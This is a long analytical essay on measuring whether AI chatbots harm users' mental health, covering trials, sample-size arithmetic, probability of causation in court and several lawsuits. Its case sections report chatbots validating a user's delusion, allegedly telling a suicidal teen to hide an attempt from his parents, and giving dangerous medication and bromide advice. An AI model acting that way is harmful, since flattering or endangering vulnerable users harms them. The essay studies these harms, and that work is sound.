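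Other trials of access have had mixed results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that after six weeks, people with a well-being app called Flourish felt 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than a control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting to an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

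### Asking users to stop

People who have never tried a chatbot are getting harder to find, but researchers can ask existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

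Participants who stopped using AI chatbots for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028), and saw more people in person. Stopping had no clear effect on their emotional state or broader well-being. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as recipes and ideas for work, which is direct evidence about what chatbots replace.

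The loneliness result is less secure than the design suggests, because the two groups dropped out at different rates. The final survey reached 85.9% of those who stopped for two weeks but only 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the first group could earn $80 for abstaining and the second only $5.71. If the extra people who left the control group had become half a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed, their absence alone would make stopping look better by about 0.07 standard deviations, which is most of the effect. Weighting the data to allow for dropout gave similar results, but this is only partly reassuring.

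Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. About 19% of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey had broken the rules, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually stopping.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depends on a chatbot for company might refuse that offer, so the trial provides little evidence about the users people worry about most.

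### Comparing versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

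In the trial's most striking result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers had not randomised how long people chatted. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, and some people chose to do more. Confounding or reverse causation could therefore explain the link. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, an hour.

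The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Even the comparison between voice and text is not fully randomised, because the main analysis adjusted for how long people chatted. The engaging voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If the extra time made some of them lonelier, that loneliness is part of the voice's effect, but adjusting for time removes it. Dropout is also a concern. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and fewer than 40% of them completed the study.

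In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how warm a chatbot was, not how long people used it. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, which acted anywhere from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

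People who used the warmer versions were 6 points sadder, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the week's conversations ended. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, so a study that compared only the two extremes would have missed the peak. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect over a month of short chats. A few people could still have been seriously harmed without changing the average much.

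The researchers also randomised the topic. People who discussed their emotions for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than people who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may have done harm, or the political ones may have done good. Comparing both groups with another 1,506 people, who had only one conversation with the AI, suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones made no difference. But this comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

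A company can compare versions on a much larger scale with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive a change. For example, OpenAI could give 99% of users a new safeguard for conversations about suicide and keep 1% on the old version for a year. It would need to assign users rather than single conversations to each group, because harm may build up over months, and record each user's group. The test would show whether the new safeguard was better than the old one.

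### Changing a single reply

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes SIM-VAIL, an audit that tested how long the effect of one rewritten reply lasts. One AI model simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania in conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored each chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

In about 500 of these conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 and continued the conversation in two separate branches, one with the original reply and one with a calmer version. Over the next five replies, the chatbot scored 0.41 points lower on average in the branch with the calmer version, and the gap did not clearly shrink.

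One chatbot reply can therefore change the rest of a conversation, and so can one user message. When the researchers rewrote the user's message before the worrying reply, the chatbot's response became much less concerning. A company could use this method to decide where to apply a safeguard.

The audit doesn't show that one reply changes a person's life. It used a simulated user with instructions to draw out unsafe answers, so it couldn't measure effects on someone's sleep or contact with friends. A drop of 0.41 points might prevent some crises or none. The scores are also uncertain. When 27 doctors rated some of the replies, their ratings correlated only moderately with one another (0.41) and with the AI's scores (0.49).

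### Encouraging people at random

When researchers can't control what people use, they can sometimes randomly choose whom to encourage. For instance, a company could offer a random half of its heavy night-time users a tool that closes the app at midnight. As in the Mexican trial, researchers would compare everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone who didn't get it.

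*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) sets out the plan for a large American trial of suicide prevention. Each week, software searched medical records for adults who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. It randomly assigned a third of them to an offer of regular contact with a care manager and a third to an offer of online training in coping skills. The rest continued with their usual care, and the researchers did not contact them. The researchers took outcomes from health records, insurance claims and death certificates, so patients didn't have to answer a survey to be included in the results.

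*Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, by Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, describes a trial that randomised 18,882 patients at four health systems. *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2022) reports that, in this trial, offering a care manager did not reduce self-harm, and patients offered the skills training harmed themselves significantly more often than those in usual care.

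Encouragement trials need very large groups. If the midnight tool changes the habits of only one in five people who are offered it, its average effect across the whole group is a fifth of its effect on those who change. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people, because the number needed rises with the square of the reduction.

### How many users a test of suicide would need

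Suppose a company gives one version of a chatbot to 5 million users and another version to 5 million more, for four weeks. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the expected count in each group is

5,000,000 × 9/100,000 × 4/52 ≈ 35 deaths

If each group did have 35 deaths, the company could not conclude that the versions were equally safe. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks would run from about 0.63 to 1.60, so the second version could be preventing over a third of suicides or causing 60% more.

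Researchers usually want a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For two groups of equal size, the expected number of deaths needed in the comparison group is roughly

7.85 × (1 + R) / (R − 1)²

where R is the risk with one version divided by the risk with the other. The figure of 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a 20% rise, R is 1.2 and the answer is about 430 deaths.

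| Rise in suicide risk | Deaths needed per group | Users per group, four weeks | Users per group, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 3.4 million | 260,000 |
| 50% | 79 | 11 million | 870,000 |
| 20% | 430 | 62 million | 4.8 million |
| 10% | 1,650 | 240 million | 18 million |
| 1% | 158,000 | 23 billion | 1.8 billion |

Neither a randomised test nor national statistics could detect a 1% rise in deaths. A four-week test of ordinary size could not detect a 20% rise either, but a long one could. If a company kept a holdout group for a year and compared it with hundreds of millions of other users, the group would need only about 2.5 million people, among whom about 220 deaths would be expected. That is about 0.2% of ChatGPT's users.

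Finding out who had died would be the harder part. A chatbot company does not normally learn of a user's death, so someone would have to link accounts to death records, which would work only in countries with good records. The calculation also assumes that a version affects everyone's risk equally. If it doubled the risk only for a small group that accounts for a tenth of expected deaths, deaths across all users would rise by only 10%.

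A test needs far fewer people if they are at high risk. Simon and colleagues expected about 4% of their patients to attempt suicide within 18 months. At that rate, detecting a 20% rise in attempts takes roughly 11,000 people per group. A chatbot company could run a similar test on users whose messages suggest that they are suicidal. If their suicide rate were 50 times the general one, the hypothetical figure used earlier, a year-long test that measured suicide deaths would need about 96,000 of these users per group.

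The company would have to randomly assign users to a chatbot version when its software first flagged them. If it assigned everyone beforehand and then compared the flagged users in each group, the version could affect who was flagged. A warmer chatbot might lead more people at fairly low risk to confide in it, and its flagged users would then die less often even if it protected nobody.

### Outcomes that stand in for deaths

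Because deaths are so rare, researchers often measure something more common that they expect to change along with them, such as messages about suicide, contact with services or sleep. A substitute like this is useful only if changing it also changes the risk of death, and a correlation between the two isn't enough to show that.

A new version of a chatbot can reduce messages about suicide without reducing the number of users in crisis. Suppose that among a million users of each version, 1,000 are in crisis. With the old version, 600 of them tell the chatbot. The new version replies to any mention of suicide with a phone number and ends the conversation, so users learn to avoid the subject and only 300 mention it. The company would see crisis messages fall by half, although just as many people are in crisis and 300 more of them are hiding it from the chatbot.

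Contact with services is just as ambiguous, since people may see a therapist because they are getting worse or because they feel more able to seek help. In the Mexican trial, access to the app made women 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month. Angelucci and colleagues could interpret this as an improvement because they had also measured depression, which fell. A company that saw only clicks on a helpline number could not tell whether users were getting worse or feeling more able to seek help, and it wouldn't know whether anyone had called.

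Sleep is a better outcome to measure because lost sleep can worsen mental illness, particularly mania. Women with access to Mindsurf slept about 10 minutes longer a night. But a test that measured only sleep would miss any effect a chatbot had on delusions or isolation without changing sleep.

How much people like or use a chatbot is a particularly poor guide to whether it helps or harms them. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions put people in a better mood right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month and their emotional health did not improve. In Mexico, use of the app fell sharply but the benefit lasted. A company that judged versions by mood or daily use could have chosen the wrong version in both cases.

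The suicide prevention trial illustrates how even a well-chosen substitute measure can mislead. Its online course taught skills that seem to explain part of the benefit of an established therapy. If the researchers had measured only whether patients practised those skills, they would have missed the increase in self-harm and might have declared the course a success.

A company could check its substitutes in the same way, by measuring both crisis messages and hospital visits for self-harm in a few very large tests. It could then see whether chatbot versions that reduce one also reduce the other. Until someone has done this, a fall in crisis messages is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot has become safer.

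### Whether it is right to randomise

One objection to randomised tests is that nobody should expose people to a suspected harm to measure it. If a company has good reason to think that a flattering version of its chatbot feeds delusions, it shouldn't assign that version to thousands of people to confirm it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* goes further and argues that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

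But companies often change their chatbots without asking users for consent. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 left no lasting comparison group. If OpenAI had first released the update to a random tenth of ChatGPT's users, fewer people would have been exposed and researchers would have had a group to compare them with. It seems odd to require consent for releasing a change to some users when no one requires it for releasing the same change to all of them.

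A company that releases an update to everyone presumably believes it is an improvement, while a researcher may be looking for harm. That difference matters for judging motives, but it doesn't change the risk to the user. A reasonable rule would let a company randomise between two versions without individual consent only if it could defend giving either one to everybody and outsiders have reviewed the plan. The company should stop the test once it has strong evidence that one version is worse.

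Researchers can often avoid the objection by randomising who receives a remedy. Zhao and colleagues gave nobody more AI than they had already chosen to use. A company that can't release a new safeguard to everyone at once can choose at random who gets it first, which delays it for no more people than any other order would. Trials of suspected harms can use volunteers and protect them. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end any conversation and report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems.

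Relying on volunteers, though, tends to leave out people in crisis. The suicide prevention trial avoided this by randomising patients first and seeking consent only from those offered help. The patients in usual care never knew they were in a study, which some people will find troubling. But if the health systems had offered the skills training to every patient who reported suicidal thoughts, they would have had no comparison group, and probably no way of noticing that the training was associated with more self-harm.

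## Judging a single case

A court deciding whether a chatbot caused a particular death can start with studies of how much chatbot use raises the risk in a group, if they exist. That increase gives a rough probability that chatbot use caused any one case in the group. The details of the case can then raise or lower this probability.

### From a group's risk to one person's

Let RR, the relative risk, be the risk of an outcome among users divided by the risk the same people would have had without the chatbot. If 100 users would have died by suicide without it and RR is 1.5, then 150 die, of which 50 deaths are extra. Someone who picks one of the 150 deaths at random has a 50 in 150 chance, or 33%, of picking one that the chatbot caused. In general,

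probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| RR | Deaths without the chatbot | Deaths with it | Extra deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Courts have therefore often looked for a relative risk (RR) above 2, because above that level the probability that the exposure caused the harm is more than 50%.

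Suppose 100 deaths were expected without the chatbot. Under this threshold, no family would win at an RR of 1.9, although the chatbot would have caused 90 of the 190 deaths. At an RR of 2.1, all 210 families could win, although it would have caused only 110 of the deaths. *Causality and Association* (2007) argues that society should not have to tolerate an exposure with an RR between 1.5 and 1.9, and notes that some courts can now find a defendant liable for negligence below the threshold. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) discusses US senator Orrin Hatch's proposal for people with radiation-induced cancer. Everyone who fell ill after exposure would receive a share of full compensation equal to the probability of causation. At an RR of 1.9, each of the 190 families would get 47% of full compensation.

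Nobody can apply either rule to chatbots yet, because there appears to be no reliable estimate of RR for suicide or psychosis among their users.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Tian and Pearl (2000) proved in *Probabilities of causation* that the formula is exact if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the outcome, but either assumption could be false for chatbots.

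Confounding usually makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 20 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, compared with 10 in 100,000 non-users, but 15 in 100,000 users would have died without the chatbot because more of them were already ill. Comparing users with non-users gives a relative risk (RR) of 2 and a 50% probability that the chatbot caused a given user's suicide. The correct RR is 20/15, or 1.33, and the correct probability is 25%.

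If a chatbot prevents some deaths, the formula can understate the probability that it caused a particular one. Suppose 200 users would have died without a chatbot, and it saves 100 of them but causes the deaths of 100 other users. The total is still 200, so RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chatbot caused half of the deaths. Tian and Pearl show that when an exposure can both cause and prevent harm, the formula gives only the lowest possible probability, again assuming no confounding. The highest is usually 100%. A company therefore can't cite an RR of 1.2 as proof that its chatbot probably didn't cause a particular death. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out, an RR below 2 means only that we can't be sure the probability is above 50%. In court, that uncertainty usually hurts the family, which has to prove its case.

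The formula also misses the harm a chatbot does by making something happen sooner when it would have happened anyway. In an example from Greenland and Robins, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, compared with 18 if they had not been exposed. The radiation may have caused six cases and left the other 18 unaffected, or it may have made all 24 soldiers develop leukaemia five years sooner. In the second scenario it harmed all 24, but the counts are the same, so the formula gives 25% in both. Similarly, a study that counts psychotic episodes over a whole year will miss the harm if a chatbot brings them forward from November to March.

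Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a lawyer's critique of how legal guides use this point, responds that researchers can calculate RR separately for different periods after exposure. That would help here, since a count taken in June would include the early episodes. But it doesn't always solve the problem. In an example from Greenland and Robins, an exposure halves everyone's remaining life and doubles the death rate at every moment. The formula then gives 50% for any period, although the exposure shortened every life.

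A single RR can also hide large differences between people. Schachtman Law quotes an example from the American judges' manual on scientific evidence, in which an average RR of 1.5 could consist of an RR of 5 in a tenth of the population and 1.1 in everyone else. The probability of causation would be 80% for the first group and 9% for the rest, but a court that knew only the average would use 33% for everybody.

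Researchers disagree about how narrowly to define the group. According to Tian and Pearl, the statisticians Freedman and Stark argued that a court should consider only people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this would shrink the group to one person, whose probability is either zero or one and whom nobody can study. They recommend using the most specific group that has reliable data. For a teenager who died after months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, that group might be adolescents with earlier suicidal thoughts who used a chatbot heavily, if researchers had studied them.

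### What the details of a case can add

The details of a case can considerably change the probability that the chatbot caused the harm. If RR is 1.5, the odds that the chatbot caused a given psychotic episode are 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Suppose the patient's delusion repeats an idea that the chatbot introduced, and that such repetition is four times as common in episodes caused by chatbots as in other episodes. The odds become 4 to 2, or a probability of 67%. The figure of four is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, so investigators have to judge from experience how much weight to give a detail.

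Timing is the most basic check, because a conversation can't have caused something that came before it. But the first sign of an illness may be hard to date, and when someone uses a chatbot every day, any crisis will come soon after a conversation.

A history of illness makes it more likely that the person would have become ill anyway. It may also make the person easier to harm, so it doesn't settle the question in the company's favour.

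Chat logs are more informative when the user acted on something specific that the chatbot suggested first. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father is suing OpenAI over his suicide. Mathias had written on the back of a painting, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." His father says that "flourishing" and the Greek word for it came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT introduced the idea, the logs would be good evidence that it influenced how he thought about his suffering, but weaker evidence that it caused his death, since people can use a chatbot's words to describe despair that began elsewhere.

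Investigators also look for other causes, such as drugs, lost sleep or a bereavement. Finding one doesn't rule out the chatbot, because the two may have acted together.

Finally, they can look at what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot and then went back to it. Doctors use the same test for suspected drug reactions. If a rash fades when a patient stops a drug and returns when they restart it, the drug probably caused the rash, provided nothing else changed. The test can help in cases of psychosis, but not after a suicide.

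### The "You're Not Crazy" case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who stopped using a chatbot and later restarted. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic before.

A woman began using GPT-4o after losing sleep during a 36-hour stretch on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before, and among other things she asked whether he had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". During another sleepless night she became more and more convinced, and ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're not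 stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother.

Her delusions cleared up in hospital, but three months later they returned.

| | Before the first episode | During recovery in hospital | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Long conversations | Apparently stopped | Long conversations |
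| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Being reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Very little | Sedative at bedtime if needed | Little, because of air travel |

The relapse can't show which change was responsible, because every row of the table changes along with the first. Stimulants and lack of sleep can both contribute to psychosis, and antipsychotics treat it whatever the cause. The case therefore only superficially resembles the rash that fades and returns.

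The chat logs are more useful. They show ChatGPT encouraging a belief about an AI, and Ms. A went on to hold that belief firmly. But the idea that her brother had left something for her to find seems to have come from her, before any of the encouraging replies that Pierre and colleagues quote. She may already have been falling ill. By the second episode, ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", but she still became ill again. This slightly weakens the case that GPT-4o's agreeableness was necessary for the first episode, though she might have been more vulnerable the second time.

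ChatGPT probably influenced what she believed and how sure she was of it. It is much less clear whether she would have stayed well without it. Pierre and colleagues conclude only that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use, and do not claim that the chatbot caused it.

Her later life could provide more evidence. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work. If she stays well through other sleepless periods while taking the stimulant, that would suggest the chatbot contributed to her illness. A relapse without the chatbot would be evidence against that. Doctors can't ethically test this by asking her to go back to her earlier use of it.

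### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

The four types proposed by Torous and his co-authors describe what a chatbot might have done in a case like Ms. A's. In the Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues used them to classify the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. One patient did not fit any of the types.

| Type | Role of the chatbot | Would the patient have been ill without it? | Patients |
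|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person | No | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms by validating distorted ideas | Yes, but less severely | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user | Unclear | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of a delusion | Probably | 6 |

The large number of amplifiers fits the view that chatbots worsen an illness more often than they start one. This is compatible with the finding that 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, because most had been in psychiatric care before and someone can have early symptoms before a first episode.

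These counts summarise judgements about causation and don't test it. The raters used clinicians' notes, not chat logs, which may explain why they found no "co-author" cases, since a story that develops over many messages is easiest to see in the messages themselves. They agreed on 83% of classifications, and nobody has clinically validated the scheme. It's also unclear whether the six "object" cases belong in the count. A case was supposed to count only if using the AI made the patient worse, which isn't obvious if the AI was merely what the delusion was about.

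One patient can also fit several types. Ms. A could be a catalyst case because she had never been psychotic, or an amplifier case because she had a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking" and had raised the idea about her brother herself. She could also be a co-author case because she and ChatGPT developed the idea together. The choice matters in court because, if a chatbot was an amplifier, the company could argue that it should pay only for the extra harm, not for the whole illness.

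### What courts mean by a cause

Under the usual legal test, the "but-for" test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This is the counterfactual definition of a cause, and it is known to fail when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. If a chatbot and an online forum both urge a man to stop taking his medication on the same evening, and either would have been enough to persuade him, he would have stopped without the chatbot and also without the forum, so under the but-for test neither caused him to stop.

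Partly to close this gap, some courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, though, conduct doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The test helps the man whom two sources misled, but most families still have to address what would have happened otherwise.

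When several causes were all necessary, as the stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot may have been for Ms. A, each passes the but-for test. Causation alone therefore can't determine how to divide compensation among those responsible. Greenland and Robins give the example of lung cancer in smokers who worked with asbestos. Some of these smokers would have stayed well if either exposure had been absent, so the shares of cases due to smoking and to asbestos can add up to more than 100%. Greenland and Robins note that these patients usually got full compensation from whoever was responsible for the asbestos.

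Courts also ask whether the conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning that the link between them is close enough to justify liability. This matters particularly for suicide, because American courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though there are important exceptions. The test also considers whether the harm was foreseeable, so it concerns responsibility as well as causation.

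The comparison a court has to make depends on the legal claim. In Raine v. OpenAI, the *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the product's dangers. For the design claim, the court would compare ChatGPT with a version that had a safer design, and for the warning claim, with the same ChatGPT plus a warning that Adam Raine or his parents would have seen and acted on. The parents could win on either claim without showing that their son would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed.

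### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines and OpenAI both rely on Adam's chat history. In *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, Arshad (2025) reports that Adam's parents say he first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and later confided in it about his mental health. They say it sometimes offered him crisis resources but often did not, discouraged him from telling them about an earlier suicide attempt, and gave him information that helped him end his life. OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The parents blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and sycophancy, and call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

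OpenAI replied in a court filing on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI concluded that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that any harm came at least partly from his misuse of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm.

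His earlier suicidal thoughts raise the chance that he would have died anyway, but they don't show that he would have died in April 2025. He had lived with such thoughts for years, and most teenagers who have them do not die by suicide. His parents mention the thoughts in their own complaint, so the two sides disagree mainly about what his history implies.

The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often gave the recommended response, but they would count for more if the rest of its replies had been safe. Telling someone to call a helpline does not cancel out later advice to hide their distress from their parents.

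Breaking the terms of use matters for deciding who is responsible and may affect what OpenAI owes the family, but it doesn't change what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

The allegation about hiding the attempt may be the most important one for causation, because it describes a specific way a different reply could have changed the outcome. If the logs show that Adam was about to tell his parents and dropped the idea after ChatGPT's reply, a reply encouraging him to tell them might well have led to him getting help. If he had already firmly decided not to tell them, the reply probably made less difference.

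### Is suicide too unpredictable to blame on a chatbot?

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that we understand suicide too poorly to say that a chatbot caused one. It cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intention in the previous week or month. It also describes a psychiatrist who lost three patients, none of whom had told him they meant to harm themselves. The article questions how plaintiffs can be so sure why a suicide happened when experts can't predict one even in a person they are treating.

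Confident claims about single deaths deserve this scepticism, but we can sometimes explain an event that we couldn't have predicted. Doctors can't tell which smokers will get lung cancer, yet if smoking multiplies the risk by 20, the formula gives a 95% probability that smoking caused any given smoker's lung cancer. The probability of causation depends on how much the exposure multiplies the risk, and the outcome can be hard to predict even when that number is large.

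The same point counts against a common argument for blaming the chatbot, that the person was unlikely to die without it. If a chatbot raised someone's yearly risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, they were very unlikely to die with or without it. If they did die, the probability that the chatbot caused their death is still only 33%.

Techdirt also describes a woman who wasn't suicidal when she went to the cinema but attempted suicide that night. Techdirt takes this as evidence that the impulse comes from within. It could equally suggest that what a person hears during those few hours matters a great deal, for better or worse. If suicide is as hard to understand as Techdirt says, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death is also too confident.

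Techdirt accepts that chatbots can make things worse for someone already in crisis. This concession matters because making things worse can be enough to make a survivable crisis fatal. Under American law, a company generally can't escape liability merely because a healthier person would have been unharmed. It can still argue that the person's illness would have led to the same death at about the same time.

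### Shorter chains of cause and effect

Some cases can be judged without knowing why a person became suicidal. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

General causation is hardly in doubt here, because doctors have long known that reducing anti-seizure medication can cause seizures, which can be fatal. Investigators can check whether the schedule in the chat was dangerous, whether her pharmacy records and remaining pills suggest that she followed it, and whether she died of a seizure. Unlike a gradual loss of hope, each of these steps leaves physical or written evidence.

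The counterfactual is still uncertain. She may have already decided to stop taking her medication and asked only how to do it. Without ChatGPT, she might have asked a doctor, carried on with the medication or stopped it all at once, which could have been even more dangerous. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose investigators are 95% sure that she followed the schedule, 90% sure that the reduction led to her death if she did, and 70% sure that she would not have made an equally dangerous reduction without the chatbot. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 60% that the chatbot caused her death, and the largest source of doubt is what she would have done without it.

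Psychosis can also have a short causal chain. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is a known poison that can cause psychosis, and a blood test can detect it.

Delayed treatment is harder to judge. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. He would have to show when he would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and that treatment then would have prevented the clot or made it less serious.

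### The lawsuits as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused someone's death or mental illness. Judges have mainly ruled on which cases can go ahead and where.

The judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death, because at that stage a judge asks whether the family would have a case if its allegations were true. A settlement doesn't decide causation either, and Techdirt says that companies have settled many such lawsuits.

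In February 2026, a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The increase is not evidence that any particular claim is true.

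A federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg let the case continue alongside related state cases. He ruled on whether the cases overlapped too much and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. In another federal case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

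State governments have also sued. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can often win such a case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving what would have happened to any particular user. These lawsuits could therefore lead to penalties or changes to ChatGPT without settling whether it caused harm in individual cases.

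Bernard and Hendrix compare the eight lawsuits to the states' claims against Meta over social media. Meta settled those claims in August 2026, so a court in a chatbot case can't learn from the outcome whether Meta's apps harmed any particular child.

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), negligence and wrongful death claims in private lawsuits will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. The families in San Francisco are also relying on strict product liability, under which they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says that strict product liability covers only products and that ChatGPT is a service. Even if the families win that argument, they will still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm.

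## What records AI companies would need to keep

Most methods for testing whether a chatbot harms people require knowing who used which version, when and for how long. Usually only the AI company can record this, and researchers can't reconstruct it if the company deleted it or never recorded it.

### A list drawn from the methods

The table below lists the records needed to use these methods. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its model. Memory is what the chatbot stores about a user from earlier conversations. A safety classifier is software that scores messages for signs of danger.

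| Record | Analysis that needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and system prompt for each conversation | Comparing versions of a chatbot |
| When each user received an update, and any test group they were in | Natural experiments and holdouts |
| Contents of memory | Judging a single case, or rerunning a conversation |
| Safety-classifier scores, with the classifier's version | Tracking signs of distress over time |
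| Warnings and crisis referrals shown | Testing safeguards, and claims that a company failed to warn |
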